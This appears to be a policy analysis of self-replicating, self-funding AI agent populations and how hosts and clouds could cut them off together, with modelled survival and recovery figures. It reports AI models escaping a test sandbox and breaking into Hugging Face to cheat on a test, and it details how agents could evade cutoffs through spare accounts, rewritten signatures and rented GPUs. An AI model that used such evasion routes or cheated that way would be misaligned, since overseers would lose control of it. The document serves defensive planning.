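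Published identity rules differ more between individual companies than between kinds of supplier. The 2024 know-your-customer proposal would have covered services like GPU server rental, but without that rule each company decides for itself. Two small server companies have faced pressure to collect more information. ishosting used to moderate its customers by hand, but says it introduced identity checks because AI had brought it hundreds of suspicious applicants with stolen or generated documents and cards. The check usually takes five minutes. Under ServerAstra's *Customer Verification & Crypto Payment Information Policy*, the company asks for documents only when it sees a risk, but it also asks for extra information about crypto payments because the exchange that converts them may demand it. On a marketplace that takes payment straight from a crypto wallet, the supplier may know only the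 customer's wallet address.

None of these suppliers can easily tell an agent population from a legitimate business. A server with eight busy GPUs and many small encrypted requests looks like one that a start-up is using to run its own model. A supplier could look inside some rented machines, but doing so without a specific complaint would drive away its other customers.

Supply may limit agents more than vetting does. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median price for GPUs released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the previous generation rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. Agents that need B300s have to bid against AI companies for them, and self-hosting loses money on the older chips that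 are easier to get.

### What agents have managed in tests

Some of the skills are already within models' reach. In AISI's tests, models did best on the early RepliBench steps, which include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

After renting a GPU, an agent leaving its host would have to set up a model on it. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested this kind of installation in their 2026 self-replication experiments. Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, so the researchers had them install and start a Qwen model on another machine. The Decoder reports that the best models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. However, the agents broke into the machines instead of renting them, and Euronews (2026) notes that the researchers had planted the security flaws. The 81% therefore doesn't measure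 whether an agent could pass a rental company's checks or pay the rent.

An earlier benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), gave models five tasks with ordinary command-line tools and found significant obstacles to lasting replication. The models it tested are now more than a year old, so the Palisade result is the better guide to installation. None of the three evaluations had an agent rent an eight-GPU server with money it had earned and keep a trillion-parameter model running there for weeks.

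Suppliers keep making the technical part easier. vLLM's instructions for starting Kimi K3 are essentially one command, and Vast.ai's *Kimi K3* offers templates that start the model on suitable GPUs. A capable agent can now get the model to answer with modest effort, but serving 384 agents without the slowdowns that *ThunderAgent* measured takes much more skill.

### Whether refusal by hosts still matters

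An agent can't switch to rented GPUs after it has lost its last supplier, because it has no model left to plan the move. It has to prepare while some host, router or relay is still serving it, or keep a small model running somewhere. It has plenty of warning if hosts refuse it one at a time over several weeks, but if they all refuse on the same afternoon, only agents that have already prepared can continue.

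The cost then rules out most small operations. A lone agent that earns $12 a day can pay for $10 of tokens but not for a $526 machine. It could switch to a small model for $10 to $32 a day, but would probably earn less. Nearly all the self-funding agents seen so far are in this position, so refusal by every host would come close to shutting them down.

A thousand agents that pooled their money and could fill three B300 servers might pay less than they had paid hosts, and they would no longer depend on hosts that could refuse them. The hosts' refusals would still have helped, because agents once scattered over dozens of hosts and many accounts would now depend on three machines. Switching off one machine would stop more than 300 agents at once, without anyone having to recognise them by their prompts.

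A cloud provider also has more reason to vet a customer who rents such a machine than a host has to vet one who spends $50 a month. Renting eight B300s costs about $62,000 a month, and even a 20% margin leaves the provider $417 a day, enough to pay someone to find out who the customer is and call them back now and then. A fake company with a convincing website might pass these checks, but it would have to keep passing them at every cloud it moved to.

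The gain is smaller if the agents can rent again. Their files are on other servers, so a new machine needs only the weights. At a gigabit per second, a trillion-parameter model takes a little over an hour to download, and Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about three and a half hours. Sarı's index alone covers 75 providers, about three times the 26 listings for Kimi K3, though far fewer will have eight B300s free on a given day. A provider that removes the agents without telling anyone may therefore interrupt them for only a few hours.

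## Cutting off an agent population across all hosts at once

If one host or cloud removes an agent without telling the others, the agent can move to one of them. A coordinated cutoff is meant to prevent this by cutting the agent off everywhere at once. Nobody appears to have tried this against AI agents, though police and companies have carried out most of the steps separately, mainly against malware.

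### The procedure

Suppose about a thousand copies of one agent are running on rented servers and buying inference from dozens of hosts. A cutoff would have seven steps:

1. Detect the population. Server companies, victims and security firms can do this now, usually because an agent has caused trouble. Nobody has the job of looking for agents that pay their bills and bother no one.
2. Find features that identify it. With a copy of the agent's files, a security firm or a body such as AISI could pick out passages that every copy sends to its model. Hosts have no agreed way to check how many lawful customers send the same passages.
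3. Decide who has authority. Each host and router can act under its own terms, and a court can order those in its country to act. No public body has the task of declaring that a population has no responsible person, or of hearing from an owner who turns up later.
4. Share the features. The security firm could email sixty hosts tomorrow. It would lack verified contacts, a common format and protection from lawsuits if it had made a mistake.
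5. Refuse service together. A host that screens text can block a passage within minutes, and a router can close accounts. They would need to agree on an hour, and routers would have to treat a refusal as final instead of trying the next host.
6. Check what survives. Hosts can count how often the blocked passages still arrive, and investigators can watch the agents' wallets. Nobody is responsible for putting these counts together.
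7. Repeat. The security firm can look for new features in the surviving copies, but someone has to pay it to keep doing so for months.

Server companies should delete the agents' files during the same hours, while the agents have no model to plan a move with.

The least settled question is who has the authority to order a cutoff. A court can sometimes act against people it can't identify. In 2010, Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants over Waledac, a network of hijacked computers, and a US judge ordered a registry to disable 277 web addresses before the defendants had heard of the case. Someone harmed by an agent population could try the same approach, but a judge would want evidence of the harm, and a US order wouldn't bind a host in Hangzhou.

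Another legal problem for hosts that act together without a court order is that they compete with each other, so a customer they refused by mistake might accuse them of an illegal boycott. A government request might reduce that risk but wouldn't necessarily remove it.

The plan would also be hard to keep secret. An agent that learns of it can rewrite its files, open spare accounts or rent a GPU, so the security firm would have to give the features to dozens of companies in several countries without the agents finding out. It could tell the largest hosts and routers a day ahead and the rest an hour ahead, but the small hosts would have little time to check for mistakes.

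### Who could pass the features around

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main working channel for sharing information among AI companies. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that members signed in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information through the channel. Amazon and Microsoft sell open-weight models, but no independent host or router takes part.

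The agreement covers flaws in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes threats as attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models, so an abandoned agent that pays for its tokens wouldn't count as one. A member could report that its model had learned to copy itself, because model autonomy counts as a dangerous capability. But that report would describe the model and wouldn't necessarily help a host find the copies. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says the information members have exchanged so far includes security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards).

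The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes sharing information from responding to an incident, which means containing it in real time. It warns that a system for receiving reports doesn't give anyone the capacity to act on them. A cutoff across all hosts would need both a way to share information and the capacity to respond.

US government channels are less developed:

- President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as the first such centre for a technology instead of an industry. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that officials were still discussing it in February and had no completion date.
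- CISA (2025), the government's cybersecurity agency, has published a playbook for partners that want to share AI incidents voluntarily.
- A group set up in July 2026 brings AI developers together with providers of essential services. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that it includes developers of open models, but it deals with software vulnerabilities.
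- A new Homeland Security council for sharing threats lacks the liability protection that its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Hosts worried about lawsuits would miss that protection.

Hersman (2026) argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for an AI threat fusion centre, an office that pools intelligence from many sources.

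The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, may be the most promising group to coordinate a cutoff because some hosts belong to it. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists Fireworks AI, Crusoe and Hugging Face as members. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that OpenClaw was a founding partner. OpenClaw's developers would know which parts of an agent's text come from the public framework. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that those three companies were absent at the launch.

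In August, alliance members proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would confidentially report AI incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among its drafters. SAFE might publish detection rules that software can read, which is roughly what a host would need. But Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) reports that SAFE is meant for shared learning, not enforcement, and it was still a draft.

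A population of agents copied from one set of files has a signature, at least until the copies rewrite it. Jacob Krell, a security director at Suzu Labs, told Muncaster that agent failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy", which fairly describes an ordinary agent that suddenly misbehaves.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 doesn't bind any independent host or router. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press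 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty even for these six companies.

Two of the six signatories are involved in hosting, since Google runs a cloud and Nvidia sells inference through OpenRouter. The six also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could discuss a cutoff procedure at those meetings. But DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and OpenRouter would not be obliged to follow any procedure they adopted.

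### What to refuse

Hosts could refuse particular accounts, any request with a recognisable trait of the agents, or everyone who uses a certain model.

| Target | Reach | Harm to lawful users |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Agents on accounts that investigators have traced, until they open others | Small, unless many customers share an account |
| Recognisable traits | Matching agents at every host or router that screens text | Falls on customers whose text also matches |
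| A whole model | Every agent using that model at the hosts that comply, until it switches models | Falls on everyone who uses the model there |

Closing accounts does the least damage, but investigators have to trace each one. If a thousand agents each have their own account and investigators find 300 of the accounts, the other 700 agents keep running.

Blocking requests that share a trait, such as a passage of text, can catch agents that nobody has traced, but some lawful customers may send the same text. OpenRouter has more than five million developers, so a passage that matched one in 10,000 of them would wrongly cut off more than 500 people. Hosts could reduce that number by counting matches for a day before they block anything, and by choosing passages from the agent's own files instead of from OpenClaw's. Blocking will still miss agents that have rewritten the passage and agents that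 use a host that can't read requests.

Withdrawing a whole model doesn't require identifying the agents, but it would mostly stop lawful use. By Yicai Global's count, the two most popular DeepSeek models together average 11.5 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter. A thousand agents would account for 20 billion of those, or less than 0.2%. The agents could switch to a Kimi model within minutes, while a company that had adapted a DeepSeek model to its own data would have to adapt another model from the start.

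If the agents in a population share files, the best first choice is to cut them off by their traits and close the accounts of any that investigators have traced. Cutting off a whole model makes sense only if it has an ability that the agents need and can't get elsewhere. A closed model is more likely to have such an ability.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government has already caused one whole-model cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and the government sent it an export control directive on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign national employees.

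The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. It announced this the same day and kept its other models available.

On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds was to follow. Most customers had been without Fable 5 for 19 days.

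The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The legal basis was also contested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce relied partly on its power over emerging technologies and partly on rules about foreign military intelligence. Treating API access to a model as an export was new and went against three opinions Commerce had issued since 2009. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The dispute didn't delay the cutoff because Anthropic had already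 switched the models off.

Agents are easy to cut off when they all depend on one developer's closed models. Anthropic held the weights, decided which clouds could offer its models and had to obey US law, so the government needed to send only one letter. Anthropic also didn't have to distinguish between customers. To cut off Kimi K3 in the same way, officials would have to reach the companies behind 26 listings, some of them abroad, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could still run them.

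The directive quickly removed two products from the market, but an open-weight model could still do the work that had alarmed the government. Anthropic tested several other models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and the models found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. All of them could also produce the one working demonstration of an attack.

### What a cutoff costs defenders

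People who investigate rogue agents also need capable models. In July 2026, a system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes while their control servers moved between public services. Hugging Face first noticed the attack when its own AI software connected several warning signs in its security data.

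The staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. They sent it to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days, and no stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems.

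OpenAI later revealed that the attackers were its own models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that the models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Since OpenAI was running the test, the models were presumably on machines it controlled, so no independent host could have cut them off.

A cutoff based on traits would have the same problem. An investigator who pastes an agent's instructions into a hosted model to find out what the agent does would be sending the passage that hosts were blocking. Hosts would need to exempt approved investigators, which would give agents a reason to steal an investigator's account.

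Such exemptions exist. Soni and Singh report in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at Robert W. Baird, told them that developers should control who gets which capabilities instead of removing safeguards. But a company that had never needed such access would have to apply for it during an emergency.

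Withdrawing a whole open-weight model could hurt defenders more. If every host had stopped selling GLM-5.2 that week, Hugging Face could still have run its own copy on its own hardware, but a hospital or small software company without that hardware couldn't have. Speaking about restrictions in general, Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh that attackers gain an advantage if they keep access and defenders lose it.

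Uren reports that both the US and Chinese governments were considering limits on Chinese AI companies or their models for other reasons. American officials accused Moonshot AI of training its models on the output of American models. Uren argued against an outright US ban, partly because of the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson from the attack and advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it. It added that this advice was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

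### How many agents survive

Suppose a population has 1,000 agents, and hosts serving 90% of them carry out a cutoff. The other 100 agents notice nothing. Of the 900 displaced agents, some will find another host. If *h* is the share of agents whose hosts act, and *f* is the share of displaced agents that find another host, then:

survivors = 1,000 × [1 − *h*(1 − *f*)]

If 80% of the displaced agents find another host, 720 return to work, and together with the 100 untouched agents they make 820. If only 10% do, 90 return and 190 survive. Survivors that copy themselves can rebuild the population. With a doubling every ten days, the time it takes is:

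days to recover = 10 × log₂(1,000 ÷ survivors)

| Displaced agents that find another host | Survivors | Days to return to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 820 | 3 |
| 50% | 550 | 9 |
| 10% | 190 | 24 |
| None | 100 | 33 |

Recruiting more hosts does little if displaced agents can still easily find a new one. If 80% of displaced agents always found a new host, raising participation from 90% to 99% would reduce the survivors among 1,000 agents only from 820 to 802. In practice, recruiting more hosts should also make a new one harder to find. If that lowered *f*, the share of displaced agents that find a new host, from 80% to 10%, only 109 agents would survive at 99% participation.

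The formula assumes that participating hosts recognise every agent. If they recognise only 90% of them, 271 agents survive instead of 190, and the population recovers in 19 days instead of 24.

Doubling every ten days is also a strong assumption. At the earlier costs of $10 a day to run an agent and $100 per copy, each agent would have to earn $20 a day. If each earned $12 a day, doubling would take 50 days, and 190 survivors would need about four months to get back to 1,000. Agents that steal computing power or money could double much faster.

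Repeated cutoffs can eliminate a population if they come faster than it recovers. When each cutoff leaves 19% of the agents, the next has to follow within 24 days. With weekly cutoffs, 59 agents would be left after the second, 18 after the third and probably none after the sixth. When each cutoff leaves 82%, the hosts would have to repeat it more often than every three days. Few security teams could keep that up, so a cutoff with too many gaps would mostly just interrupt the agents briefly.

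### Emotet's return

A population can recover even after a successful operation against it, as Emotet did. Emotet was malware that infected computers through email attachments, and its operators sold access to those computers to other criminals. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected machines. In January 2021, police from eight countries jointly took over its control servers.

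The police went beyond refusing service and removed Emotet from infected computers. These computers took instructions from Emotet's servers, so the police used the servers to send them an update that deleted the malware in April. In November, when Emotet had been gone for less than ten months, another criminal network, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it on computers that TrickBot had already infected.

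An agent population would be harder to clean up this way if its copies didn't take orders from a central server, because there would be no channel for sending them an update. Server companies would have to delete the files one machine at a time. But agents need a steady supply of inference, whereas Emotet could keep running on infected computers without buying anything. Cutting off inference could stop the agents without access to their servers.

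Emotet returned because people who still had its code rebuilt it. Agents could return without a human criminal, because any surviving copy has the code. One copy on an unchecked server could start again months later, as soon as some host accepted its requests. Hosts would therefore have to keep screening for the agents' features long after the traffic stopped.

### Whether partial cutoffs breed tougher agents

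A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* compared partial suppression to antibiotic resistance. A treatment that stops too early kills the most vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. A partial cutoff might likewise remove agents with only one account and leave those with several routers, sealed hosts or their own GPUs. eggsyntax agreed that this was a danger if agents were evolving, but could also imagine futures with only a few replicators and little variation among them.

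Agents pass on such traits easily because a copy gets all its parent's files, including any list of spare suppliers. An agent can also improve on purpose, for example by adding a second supplier to its settings after one refuses to serve it. Every later copy would then have that second supplier.

Suppose 950 of the 1,000 agents are ordinary and survive a cutoff 15% of the time, while the other 50 are tough and survive 95% of the time. The first cutoff leaves about 142 ordinary agents and 48 tough ones, the same total of 190 as before. The next table shows what happens if hosts repeat the cutoff every week and both types double every ten days.

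| Agents left after | If all agents are alike | With 50 tough agents at the start |
|---|---|---|
| First cutoff | 190 | 190 |
| Second cutoff | 59 | 108 |
| Third cutoff | 18 | 122 |
| Fourth cutoff | 6 | 177 |

By the fourth cutoff, 99% of the survivors are tough, and the population is growing again. So the commenter is right about which agents remain. But the cutoffs left fewer tough agents than there would have been without them. The original 50 would have grown to 214 in those three weeks instead of 175, alongside about 4,000 ordinary agents.

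The result is worse if agents compete for limited work or victims. Suppose there is only enough income for 1,000 agents, the population has reached that limit, and 50 of the agents are tough. One cutoff removes most of the ordinary agents, and the survivors can then take over their income. The population returns to 1,000 after 24 days, with 250 tough agents. A second cutoff would then leave 350 survivors, compared with 190 after the first. This case is the closest match to antibiotic resistance, and it is plausible for agents that support themselves, because the known market for their services is tiny.

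Toughness also costs money, which slows an agent's spread. If an agent that earns $12 a day spent another dollar a day on spare accounts and deposits, it would need 100 days instead of 50 to save for a copy. When hosts aren't cutting anyone off, ordinary agents would therefore spread faster than tough ones and regain some of their share. The extra dollar would make little difference to a high earner.

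Hosts can also use these numbers to judge whether to wait for better coverage. Suppose they could act now with 90% coverage or in 30 days with 99%, and 10% of displaced agents find another host in either case. If they wait, the population grows to 8,000, and the cutoff leaves 872. If they act now, the 190 survivors grow to 1,520 by day 30, and a second cutoff with 99% coverage leaves 166. Acting early would leave more agents than waiting only if it weakened the second cutoff so much that more than 57% of agents survived it, instead of 11%.

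Selection alone didn't do much damage in the example, where the second cutoff left 35%, but learning might. If most of the survivors responded to the first cutoff by arranging several suppliers, the second could easily leave more than 57%. A weak first attempt is therefore the most likely to do harm, because it warns agents but displaces few of them. Hosts that can displace most of a population should usually go ahead, while investigators use other means against the agents that remain. In the example, only about 48 tough agents remain after the first cutoff, few enough to trace individually through their servers and wallets.
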